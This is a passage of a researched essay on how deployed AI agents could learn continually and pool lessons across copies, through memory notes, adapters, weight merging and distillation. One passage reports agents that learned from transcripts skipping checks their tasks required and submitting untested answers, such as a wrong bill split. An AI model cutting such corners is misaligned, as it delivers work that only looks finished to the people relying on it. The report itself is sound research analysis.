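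Tablan and colleagues ran all 97 tasks four times, finishing each round before starting the next. The baseline agent could search the policy documents but remembered nothing between tasks. A second version learned after each conversation whether it had passed, and wrote a note about it. A third version also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, and turned it into a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". The models' weights never changed.

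Mistral Large, a model whose weights are public, passed 6.4 per cent of its attempts with no memory, 10.3 per cent when it learned from the verdicts and 17.0 per cent when it learned from the corrections. With corrections, it passed 9 tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, went from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent with corrections. Of the 84 tasks Mistral never solved without memory, it solved 22 at least once with corrections. The 22 is probably a little high, because Tablan and colleagues selected the 84 tasks based on failures in the run without memory, and a second such run might have solved a few of them by luck.

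They then froze each model's notes and gave them to the other model. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8 to 31.4 per cent with the weaker model's notes, and Mistral Large rose from 6.4 to 28.9 per cent with the stronger one's. Merging can't pool lessons between different models like this, because averaging weight changes, as Hinton describes, works only between copies that started with the same weights. Sharing notes doesn't always help, though. Tablan and colleagues cite earlier research in which one model scored lower with another's notes than without them, because the notes mixed knowledge of the task with the other model's own habits.

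Mistral also scored higher with Sonnet's notes than with its own, which gave it an average of 17.0 per cent over four rounds. That average includes the first round, when the store was still filling up. Its fourth-round score with its own notes, 23.7 per cent, is a fairer comparison and narrows the gap to about five points.

The agent met every task four times, so its notes may have worked as an answer key. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that the notes helped a different model. The second point is weak because an answer key would help a different model too. The first round is more informative. By the time the agent reached the last tasks in that round, the store held notes on most of the others, yet the agent scored about the same as the baseline. So notes on one task helped little with the rest, which Tablan and colleagues attribute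 to the benchmark, where most tasks depend on their own rule.

A copy can therefore pass on the rule for a situation that recurs, which would be very useful in bookkeeping or customer service, where most situations do. The experiment doesn't show that notes make copies better at situations that none of them has met. It also used only correct feedback and ran each condition only once. Mistral was unreliable even with the right rule in the store, and when it passed a task in one round, it passed again in the next only 65 per cent of the time.

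### Context compared with weights

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, avoided the answer-key problem by scoring the agent on each task before it learned anything from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier, different tasks. They used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion weights, on 109 tasks in four settings: repairing one code library, organising files through a set of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and fixing queries to a financial database. Tasks within a setting had much in common, and the agent worked through each setting's tasks in five random orders.

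The agent could learn by keeping transcripts of its earlier attempts in its context (up to a fixed length), by training an adapter, or both. The most successful adapter training used GRPO, which compares many attempts at the same task. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agent solved. The context rows use the best-performing selection rule, which kept only successful transcripts and stopped adding them when the space ran out.

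| What changed as the agent worked | Code library | File apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Adapter only | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Context alone added about 21 points and the adapter alone about 8. Adding the adapter to the best context rule raised the average by another 2.2 points, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the two averages. The adapter did raise the average under all four selection rules that Mirtaheri and colleagues tried, by as much as 6.3 points, so it probably helps a little.

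Over a few dozen tasks, these results favour Lambert. Fallah and colleagues found the opposite with CLaaS, where training the adapter easily beat in-context learning. The results may differ because the models had to learn different things. An agent repairing a code library mostly needs to know where things are and how they work, which it can get from transcripts. The model in the CLaaS test had to keep to its rules under pressure, which is closer to a habit. That would fit the idea that text conveys facts well but not skills, though the two experiments also used different models and training methods.

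With only transcripts to learn from, agents spent fewer steps looking things up, which mostly helped, but they also skipped checks that the task required. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to test it. In one of the file-app runs, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. An attempt with transcripts alone asked each roommate for $31.25 and submitted at once. An attempt that also had the adapter asked for the correct $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. Mirtaheri and colleagues think GRPO may correct shortcuts that the transcripts encourage, because it rewards results, but they haven't shown that the extra checking caused the higher scores.

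Notes can also make a model worse at what it already does well. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods of teaching Qwen3-8B a series of tasks or facts that changed over time. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. After GEPA had worked on financial questions, the model's accuracy on them rose by almost 40 per cent, but after the next stage, on biology, it fell nearly all the way back. Since the weights had not changed, the loss came from new instructions replacing or crowding out the old ones.

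Harrington and colleagues also tested the model on facts that changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, and on facts that stayed the same. GEPA learned the changed facts best, but the model's score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26 out of 1. Of the methods that change the weights, only GRPO improved on the changed facts without getting worse on the unchanged ones. The ranking reversed when the feedback was noisy. GRPO made the model worse at predicting from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days, while methods that kept the model close to its previous version did better on later years.

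They also tested chains of actions in a web application where each step depended on the last, such as creating an email label, renaming it and then applying it. A growing playbook of advice raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. On ten-step chains, every version failed almost every time, with or without the playbook. Harrington and colleagues conclude that no single method handles every kind of change, although they warn that larger models might behave differently.

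### Catastrophic forgetting and its remedies

If some skills do have to go into the weights, the company has to stop each new skill from damaging the old ones. Suppose a network has a single weight, w. The building firm's invoices need w = 1, the hospital's handover notes need w = 3, and the error on each job is the square of the distance between w and the value that job needs. Training on invoices brings w to 1. If the company then trains only on handover notes, w moves to 3 and the error on invoices rises from 0 to 4, because the training examples no longer include invoices. A real network has billions of weights, and some combination of them could often do both jobs well, but training on one job at a time does not move the network towards that combination.

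Researchers disagree about how much large models forget when they are trained further. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes experiments in which language models lost domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension as fine-tuning went on. Between one and seven billion weights, larger models lost more. In other experiments, training on a series of tasks weakened a model's safety training and its ability to follow instructions. But part of the loss is what the survey calls spurious forgetting, in which the model still has the knowledge but stops using it properly. Leaving the lowest layers of the network unchanged largely prevents this.

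Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher, is more optimistic in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* He points out that companies already train language models in a long series of very different stages, which would not work if each stage destroyed the results of the last. He credits the models' size and broad initial training, citing research in which larger models forgot less than smaller ones. That conflicts with the one-to-seven-billion result, possibly because the experiments trained the models differently. His argument holds for current practice, where a laboratory runs a handful of stages and can test each one thoroughly and redo it if something breaks. A deployment loop that updated the weights every week would go through about 50 stages a year, with less time to test and repair each one.

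The oldest remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training. If the company trains the one-weight network on equal numbers of invoices and handover notes, it ends up at w = 2, with an error of 1 on each job. A larger network can usually do better because it can use its other weights to tell the two jobs apart. Hou and colleagues report that Ibrahim and others used a small replay buffer and a careful restart of the training step size to teach new text to models of 405 million and 10 billion weights, with almost no loss on the original text.

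A deployment loop would get some replay automatically, because its copies do many jobs at once and a weekend's lessons would cover all of them. Skills that no copy used that month could still be lost. A company could keep old logs to preserve those skills, but its customers might not let it keep them indefinitely.

Another remedy limits changes to the weights that matter most for earlier skills. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, adds a penalty to the error during new training. For the one-weight network, the training program would minimise

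(w − 3)² + k(w − 1)²

Here k is large if small changes to w made performance on invoices much worse, and close to zero if they barely affected it. With k = 0, the weight moves to 3. With k = 9, it stops at 1.2, which leaves an error of 0.04 on invoices but 3.24 on handover notes. So the penalty works well when the new job can use weights that the old one hardly needs. When it can't, protecting the old skill mostly means not learning the new one.

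Laboratories often use a similar penalty that keeps a model's outputs, rather than its weights, close to those of an earlier version. In Harrington and colleagues' experiments, a method of this type was the only one of the eight to finish three unrelated tasks with no score below its starting value. But it did badly on the changed Wikipedia facts, and its score on unchanged facts fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Harrington and colleagues think the model corrupted some of its old beliefs while trying to reconcile them with the new facts. A copy that does bookkeeping would face this problem whenever a tax rate changed.

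Distillation from context is probably the remedy that best suits the deployment loop, because it turns notes into weights. Patel suggests one form of it, self-distillation, for learning from a week's work. Hou and colleagues report that on-policy training, in which the model practises on its own answers, tends to cause less forgetting because it changes the model's behaviour less. Self-distillation caused the least forgetting in the CLaaS test, but it did much worse in the test by Mirtaheri and colleagues, where a model trained with it alone solved 27.1 per cent of tasks, slightly fewer than with no learning. They suspect that the method copies the habits of a model working from context, including skipping checks.

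Lampinen compares this arrangement with an old theory about the brain, in which the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and the cortex learns it more slowly, by mixing it with other experiences. Copies could write notes during the day and have them distilled into the weights overnight. He thinks that notes, retrieval and distillation may together be enough, and that they are limited by the cost and difficulty of updating weights often, or differently for each user. But he allows that something more basic may be missing.

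A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster. Lampinen thinks language models are weakest at this kind of cumulative learning, given how many related tasks they have already trained on. Training can even make a network slower to learn later tasks, an effect called loss of plasticity, although common techniques reduce it a good deal. Weak cumulative learning could keep the loop from speeding up, because a model might remember every job it has done and still need as much experience for the hundredth as it needed for the tenth.

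## Merging the lessons of many copies into one model

At the end of the week, the company wants to combine what the bookkeeping, coding and hospital copies have learned into one model that can do all three jobs. It can collect all the copies' records and train a single model on them. It can let each copy train on its own records and combine the weights after every training step, every few dozen steps, or once at the end. Or it can use the finished copies as teachers for a new model.

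Patel's scenario depends on merging what many copies learn into one model, but he describes this step only briefly. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he concedes that pooling many separate versions of the weights into the main model "may be technically more challenging" than updating one user's weights. He expects someone to solve the problem eventually but doesn't say how.

### Training one model on everyone's records

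The company puts all the logs, corrections and scores into one collection, shuffles them and fine-tunes one model. Each batch contains invoices, code and handover notes, so each weight update reflects all three jobs. This comes closest to Hou and colleagues' ideal for continual learning, which is to keep the total error low across every job the model has encountered so far.

Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, compared joint training, in which a single model trains on every kind of task at once, with several ways of combining specialists, models each trained separately for one job. Starting from Qwen3-8B, they trained one specialist in mathematics, one in following instructions and one in using tools. They measured recovery, the share of the specialists' average improvement over the starting model that a combined model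 keeps, so 100 per cent means that it matches them overall. Joint training reached 102 per cent on these three kinds of task and 100 per cent on a second set of three tool-using jobs.

In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on pooled examples from five kinds of image task, such as reading documents and operating a computer screen, scored lower than the matching specialist on every kind, by 2.4 to 8.2 points out of 100. The comparison is uneven because the specialists also had a round of reinforcement learning. Laboratories often avoid doing reinforcement learning on all tasks at once. According to the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), joint reinforcement learning has to reconcile updates that may compete, while training on one subject after another risks making the result depend on the order.

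Central training is technically the safest choice for the deployment loop, and companies already know how to do it. But it requires all the records to be in one place, which the usual contracts with business customers rule out.

### Averaging gradients at every step

The company could instead have each copy compute gradients from its own records. The copies would then average their gradients after every training step, which is the kind of sharing Hinton has in mind. Suppose training on one copy's records would lower a certain weight by 4 units and training on another's would lower it by 2. Both copies lower it by 3, as a single machine would when training on both sets of records in one batch, so the result is the same as central training apart from rounding.

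This is much harder between customers' own sites than inside a data centre. A gradient for a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending it over an office connection at a billion bits a second would take over four hours, and training takes thousands of steps. The records would at least stay with the customer, although a gradient can sometimes reveal the example it came from.

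Averaging at every step also makes every machine wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated training run on 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so one fails roughly every 26 seconds. With averaging at every step, the chips did useful work only 58 per cent of the time, even when the program could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Copies scattered across hospitals and building firms would be less reliable than those chips. If the copies all run in the AI company's own data centres, the connections are fast enough, but the records are already there and the company might as well train centrally.

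### When adding up changes works

Copies that train apart for more than one step end up with different weights. The simplest ways of recombining them all follow one rule:

new weights = old weights + s₁ × change₁ + s₂ × change₂ + …

Each change is a copy's weights after training minus the old weights that all the copies started from, and each s is the share of that change that goes into the merged model. *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that the same formula covers averaging, where every share is one divided by the number of copies, and plain adding, where every share is 1.

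Suppose a tiny network has two weights, x and y, both starting at 0. Copy A's error on its job is (x − 1)², and copy B's error on its job is (y − 1)². Training takes A to (1, 0) and B to (0, 1). Adding their changes gives (1, 1), which reduces both errors to 0. Averaging their changes gives (0.5, 0.5), which leaves an error of 0.25 on each job.

Adding the copies' changes overshoots when the copies have learned the same lesson. If both errors are (x − 1)², each copy moves x from 0 to 1. Averaging the changes gives the correct value, 1, but adding them gives 2, where the error is as large as it was before training. Merging early would have avoided this. If each copy had moved x only from 0 to 0.1, adding would have given 0.2, the same result as one training step on both jobs together.

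Wu, Lou and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *Agent-Dice*. Close to the starting point a copy's gradient hardly changes, so the total change in its weights is roughly proportional to the gradient there. Since the sum of several gradients is the gradient of the summed error, adding the changes approximates one training step on all the jobs at once. The proof assumes that each copy's error is nearly linear over the distance its weights move, which is no longer true once a copy has trained for long. When A reaches x = 1 its gradient is zero, and joint training would stop pushing x, but adding the changes pushes x further because B's change was measured from the old starting point.

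If A needs x = 1 and B needs x = −1, both adding and averaging give 0, and merging erases both lessons. Joint training on this network would also end at 0. But in a larger network, joint training can often keep both lessons, as replay does, while merging may lose them. Suppose one firm writes 03/04 to mean the third of April and another writes it to mean the fourth of March. A model trained on both firms' invoices can learn to check which country an invoice comes from. Two copies trained separately, one on each firm's invoices, never needed to check, so each may have learned only its own firm's rule, in which case the two rules cancel when merged.

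Averaging also dilutes what each copy learned. Suppose 1,000 specialist copies each need to move a different weight from 0 to 1. After one round of averaging, every weight is at only 0.001. The copies can start again from the merged weights, but each round closes only a thousandth of the remaining gap. Halving the gap takes about 693 rounds, since 0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5, which is more than 13 years with one merge a week. Adding the changes instead would finish in one round, but only because each copy changes a different weight. If all 1,000 copies had learned the same lesson, adding their changes would move its weight 1,000 times too far.

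### Averaging every few dozen steps

Researchers have long tried to find out how rarely copies of a model can average their weights and still learn well. Google researchers proposed federated averaging in 2016 so that phones could train a shared model without sending their users' data to a server. Each phone trains the model on its own data for a while, then a server averages the phones' weights and sends the result back. Inside a data centre, the same procedure is usually called local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method.

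DiLoCo, which a Google DeepMind team led by Arthur Douillard published in 2024, treats the average change as a gradient and feeds it into a second training rule with momentum. Each move includes part of the previous one, so weights that keep moving in one direction speed up. If the rule kept nine-tenths of each previous move, the 1,000 specialists would halve the gap in fewer than 100 rounds instead of 693.

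In their 2026 experiments, Douillard and colleagues split the chips into eight groups that trained separately and synchronised each part of the model once every 24 steps. After a trillion tokens, a model with five billion weights had a mean score of 69.8 per cent on text tests, against 70.1 for one that synchronised at every step. The two methods also matched at nine billion weights, the largest size tested. In a simulation with failing chips, the separate groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time.

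Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that the largest model anyone has trained this way over the internet has 72 billion weights. Anyone with at least eight powerful graphics processors (GPUs) could join the training run. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps before sharing its changes to the weights, and by the late stages of the run the participants had merged their changes more than 3,600 times. A full set of changes would take 288 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Participants sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for the size of each and 12 for its position, which cut the message to about two gigabytes. They added the changes they left out to the next round's changes.

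Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta. It scored 67.1 against 65.6 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6 against 84.3 on HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Lidin and colleagues used about half as much training text as Meta, but they warn that the data and training recipes also differed. The result shows that infrequent averaging works at a useful scale, but it doesn't show that the method can produce a leading model of 2026.

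The participants in the Covenant run trained on portions of the same web text, so their changes mostly pointed in similar directions, and 30 steps gave them little time to drift apart. But the copies at the bank and the hospital would do different work for weeks, so if they were averaged every weekend, the dilution from 1,000 specialists would apply almost in full.

A company could get closer to the tested conditions by keeping each customer's records on that customer's computers and running thousands of short rounds overnight. This is probably the most realistic way to merge when records can't leave the customer. The customers' jobs would still differ from one another more than portions of web text do. A building firm is also unlikely to own eight of the latest GPUs, so someone would have to rent them for it, somewhere the firm trusts with its records.

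### Combining specialists that have finished training

Task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues published in 2023, applies the adding rule once to specialists that have finished training. It needs no records or further training. Xie and colleagues report that the calculation takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but choosing good shares takes hours of testing on GPUs.

Later methods try to stop the changes from interfering with one another. TIES, also from 2023, throws away each specialist's small changes. Where the remaining changes point in opposite directions, it picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. In the toy example this gives (1, 1) when the copies learned different lessons and 1 when they learned the same one, even with 1,000 copies. DARE (2024) drops changes at random and scales up the rest. Neither method can reconcile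 the two date formats, and TIES would keep one firm's rule and lose the other's.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured what happens as the number of merged specialists rises from one to nine. They built 10,866 merged models, starting from models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights and using specialists in nine subjects, from algebra to biology. The average prediction error followed a simple formula, where k is the number of specialists:

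error = floor + A/(k + b)

The error kept falling as k grew, with most of the gain coming from about the first five specialists. This is less encouraging for the deployment loop than it looks, because the error is an average over all nine subjects. A model that merges only the algebra specialist includes no specialist training in the other eight subjects, so adding more specialists is bound to look useful. The experiment doesn't show how much of the algebra specialist's skill survives. Wang and colleagues' theory for the formula suggests that much of it may be lost, because the floor is the error of a model that has moved by the average of all the specialists' changes. For the 1,000 imaginary specialists, that average would be 0.001 in each weight.

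Merged models do lose accuracy in experiments that test them on each specialist's own job. *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) describes a test in which adding up adapters for 20 image-recognition tasks kept just under 70 per cent of the specialists' accuracy. Tuning the wording of the prompts before training the adapters let simple merging keep over 93 per cent.

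The results for language models also vary a lot. In *HR-Merge*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged six adapters for Llama 3 8B, each trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. TIES kept 93.3 per cent of the separate adapters' accuracy, and their own method raised that to 94.3, mainly by improving accuracy on the weakest task. With six adapters for the same model and the same kind of task, the best method in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) kept only 80.3 per cent. *CT-Merging* (2026) points out that an average can also hide a task that the merged model now does badly.

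Reporting a merged model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialists' accuracy makes merging look better than it is, because most of that accuracy comes from the starting model. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) merged six specialists trained from a model with 35 billion weights. The specialists averaged 73.7 points on their own subjects, and the model made by averaging their weights scored 71.0, or 96 per cent as much. But the starting model had already scored 70.1, so averaging kept only 24 per cent of the specialists' gains. This share, called recovery, is the better measure for the deployment loop, because the loop depends on what copies gain from their work.

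Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that some combinations of specialists produced a merged model that failed badly whichever method they used. Conflicts between the weight changes, which TIES tries to resolve, hardly predicted which combinations would fail. Incompatible internal representations of the tasks predicted it much better. A company therefore couldn't tell whether the bookkeeper and the nurse's assistant would merge safely just by comparing their weight changes.

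Agent-Dice tested merging on agents that learn new jobs. Wu and colleagues trained three versions of a model to operate smartphone apps, each on a different set of tasks, and then merged them weight by weight. For each weight, their method discards the changes that go against the majority's direction and gives larger remaining changes a larger share of the merged result. They compared the merged model with one trained on the three sets in sequence. The table shows the percentage of individual steps that each version of OS-Atlas-Pro-7B got right on two of the sets.

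| Version | AndroidControl | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.1 | 54.7 |
| Specialist for that set | 58.0 | 76.1 |
| Trained on all three in turn | 43.5 | 75.8 |
| Merged with Agent-Dice | 51.4 | 72.3 |

Training on the sets in turn worked well for GUI-Odyssey, the last set, but the model lost what it had learned from AndroidControl. Merging gave more balanced results, but it kept only about 40 per cent of the specialist's gain on AndroidControl, compared with 82 per cent on GUI-Odyssey. With a different starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the merged agent got 41.5 per cent of AndroidControl steps right, down from 52.2 per cent before any training. Wu and colleagues still rank their method first overall because it has the best average across all the sets and measures. Voting also works poorly for rare but correct lessons. If one building firm in 500 meets a new kind of fraud, the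 change its copy makes could be outvoted.

Longer training usually takes specialists further from the weights they started with. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) saved specialists at stages from a quarter of the best training length to five times that length. Simple averaging got much worse when the specialists had trained too long, while methods that discard part of each change worked best on specialists trained well past that point. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) reports that large training steps harm merging even more. With a step size of 0.01, every merge of one small image model collapsed completely. Copies that will be merged this way should therefore take small steps and stop early, which limits what they can learn between merges.

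Adding together models that have already been specialized takes little enough compute to try every night, and it may work well enough for a few copies that have changed little. The largest of these tests merged 20 models, and they give no evidence that a single addition could combine what copies learn from thousands of jobs.

### Distilling specialists into one student

The company could also distil the specialists into one student model. This works like the self-distillation that Patel suggests, except that the specialists are the teachers and each teaches only its own job. For example, the bookkeeping specialist guides the student's attempts at invoices, and the hospital's specialist guides its handover notes. Laboratories call this multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

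The quantity that training reduces is usually a divergence, added up over all the possible next words:

divergence = sum of p × log(p/q)

Here p is the student's probability for a word and q is the teacher's. If the student gives two words equal chances and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51 using natural logarithms, and it falls to zero when the two agree. Because the student trains on all the jobs together, it can learn lessons that would cancel out if the company added the weights. For example, a student that sees invoices from both firms, each with the right teacher, can learn when to read 03/04 as April.

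Merging specialist models into one has become a common last stage in building large models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilling them into one model. *Motif 3* (2026) reports doing the same with seven specialists, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining one specialist in reasoning and tool use with another in helpfulness and safety. So companies already merge separately trained models, though only a few at a time, and they choose the training tasks themselves.

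We can compare merging weights with distillation using three of the studies. The table gives recovery in per cent. For Chang and colleagues, recovery is calculated from the average scores they report.

| Study | Specialists | How the specialists trained | Merging weights only | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 3 | Reinforcement learning | 99 | about 97 |
| Chang and colleagues | 5 | Fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning | 74 | 91 |
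| Liang and colleagues | 6 | Large-scale fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning | 24 to 42 | 97 |

Merging weights did worse as the specialists' training became heavier, while distillation held up. The number of specialists also rises down the table, but Liang and colleagues have direct evidence that distance from the starting model matters. They tested models at points along a straight line from the starting model to each specialist. Skill in understanding business questions improved mostly near the start, while general reasoning and multi-step business tasks barely improved, or got worse, until the model had almost reached the specialist. An equal average of the starting model and six specialists goes only a seventh of the way towards each specialist. It kept 74 per cent of the gain in business understanding but scored below the starting model on the other two skills.

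Merging still gives distillation a useful starting point. Liang and colleagues began distillation from the average of the weights. When they started from the original model instead, recovery fell from 91.3 to 71.4 per cent. Chang and colleagues found that their merged model, before any distillation, matched the original model after 200 distillation updates. *No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) keeps merging during distillation, adding more of a specialist's change whenever its skill lags behind. In Liang and colleagues' tests, this method kept 79.8 per cent of the gain, more than any other earlier method.

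Liang and colleagues' recipe has two further parts that would matter in a deployment loop. One gives every specialist equal weight in the training. When they weighted every word equally instead, recovery dropped to 60.7 per cent, because the multi-step business tasks produced long answers that dominated the training without improving the skill. Similarly, a copy with very long logs could crowd out the others. The other part adds a frozen copy of the merged starting point as an extra teacher, to limit how far the student drifts. Without it, recovery fell to 60.8 per cent. Even with the full recipe, skills still interfered with one another. A final round of repairs raised general reasoning from 96.9 to 99.6 per cent of its specialist's score but lowered two other skills by about a point each.

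It isn't clear that the student needs to learn from its own attempts. Xie and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning on the specialists' saved answers was about as accurate as on-policy distillation, which took 15 to 23 times as much GPU time. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, two methods that used saved answers kept only 11 and 24 per cent of the gain. But Liang and colleagues used the same step size for every method, and Xie and colleagues found that training on saved answers works best with steps about five times as large as on-policy training needs. Methods that use saved answers may therefore be better than they look in that comparison, at least for specialists that have stayed close to the starting model.

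Distillation brings back part of the privacy problem, because the student needs tasks to practise on. Liang and colleagues took tasks from the specialists' training material, choosing ones that the specialist could do and the starting model couldn't. Choosing tasks at random from the same material lowered recovery by 13.9 points. For the building firm, the best tasks to practise on would be the invoices it doesn't want to share. A company could invent similar ones, but none of these studies shows how well that would work.

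Computing time is less of an obstacle. Merging six specialists took 585 GPU-hours, or about 18 hours on the 32 GPUs that Liang and colleagues used. A company with 1,000 specialists could merge them in groups of six, then merge the results the same way, and reach a single model after four rounds. That would take about 201 merges and 118,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three days if the merges in each round ran in parallel. If every round kept 97 per cent of the gain, the final model would keep about 89 per cent.

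Both estimates are optimistic. The largest models would cost several times more to train than the one Liang and colleagues used, and by the last round each student would have to learn hundreds of jobs with the same number of weights. The studies here combine at most seven specialists, and general reasoning was already hard to fit in alongside five other skills.

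## How much each extra copy adds

A million copies at work gather a million hours of experience every hour. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for forty years gathers 80,000 hours, so the copies gather more than twelve careers' worth in one hour. How fast a merged model improves depends on how many copies a company can run and how much each extra copy learns that the others did not.

### How many copies the chips could run

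The usual way to count copies is to estimate how many tokens the available chips can produce each second, then divide by the number that one working copy needs. The most detailed recent estimate is in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. It covers the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights.

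The result depends heavily on how much input text each copy has to process. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million. Epoch AI assumes that each user needs at least 35 tokens a second. At that speed the chips could run at most about 570 million, 170 million or 14 million copies, respectively.

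Copies that work on long jobs have long contexts, so the low figure suits the building firm better than the high one. It may still be too low, because Epoch AI treats each request as new, while a real service can reuse most of its earlier calculations on the same text. But Epoch AI also guesses that the leading closed models are larger than Kimi K2.6, which would leave room for fewer copies.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates how much human work one company's models could do. It puts GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours uses about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for programming tasks that take a person an hour, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combines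 the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post on 01.me and a weaker source, estimates that the whole world could run 6.8 million copies. It assumes that each copy produces 100 tokens a second and that services keep half their capacity spare. It also assumes a peak of about 375 tokens a second per chip, while Epoch AI's figure for short requests works out at more than 5,000.

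| Estimate | Chips counted | What one copy needs | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | All Nvidia Blackwell chips | 35 tokens a second | 14 to 570 million at most |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's, for running models | The tokens that match a person's working day | 7 million |
| 01.me, March 2026 | 60 per cent of the world's AI chips | 100 tokens a second | 6.8 million |

Rival companies don't merge their models, so the estimate for a single company matters most for pooling. OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A million copies is therefore a modest number for a large company, although its chips already have other work to do. Epoch AI estimates that capacity is growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year. A copy waiting for a clerk to reply produces no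 tokens, so the same chips could keep more jobs open than these figures suggest.

### Noise

When a model learns from scores, the gradient from one job contains a weak signal about what would help and a lot of noise. For example, one invoice may have been easy, and another may have gone wrong because the supplier made a mistake. Suppose the true gradient for some weight is 1, and the gradients from single jobs have a standard deviation of 100 around it. The average of 100 jobs still has a standard deviation of 10, so a training step based on it would be mostly noise. With 10,000 jobs the standard deviation is 1, about as large as the signal. With a million jobs it is 0.1, and a second million would hardly change the step.

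McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a rule for choosing the batch size, the number of examples that go into each training step. They divide the variance of the single-example gradients by the square of the true gradient. In the example this gives 100²/1² = 10,000, which they call the noise scale. It roughly predicts the critical batch size, B*, beyond which larger batches bring little benefit. If S is the smallest number of steps that could reach a given level of skill, then with a batch of B examples

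steps needed = S × (1 + B*/B)

The table uses S = 100 and B* = 10,000, and counts each complete attempt at a job as one episode.

| Episodes per step | Steps needed | Episodes used in all |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,100 | 1.01 million |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1.1 million |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2 million |
| 100,000 | 110 | 11 million |
| 1,000,000 | 101 | 101 million |

At first, adding copies reduces the number of steps almost proportionally. Going from 100 to 1,000 episodes per step cuts the steps to about a ninth and uses hardly any more experience. But going from 10,000 to a million only halves the steps and uses fifty times as much experience.

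McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes from about 20, for a small image model, to over 10 million, for a system that played the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted these to within about a factor of ten, and it tended to rise during training as the models finished learning the easier things. For Dota matches between two teams of five, the noise scale was at least 10 million observations, well above the figure for one-on-one matches. The researchers suspect that the greater variety of situations made the gradients noisier.

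More recent experiments on language models give smaller numbers. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems. Between 512 and 8,192 answers per step, the model learned about the same amount from each answer, as long as they raised the step size along with the batch. At 16,384 and 32,768, it needed 1.6 times as many answers to reach the same score. The number of steps still fell, from 120 at 1,024 answers per step to 15 at 8,192 and 6 at 32,768, so the test did not reach the point where larger batches stop reducing the number of steps. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that performance levelled off at 2,048 examples per step.

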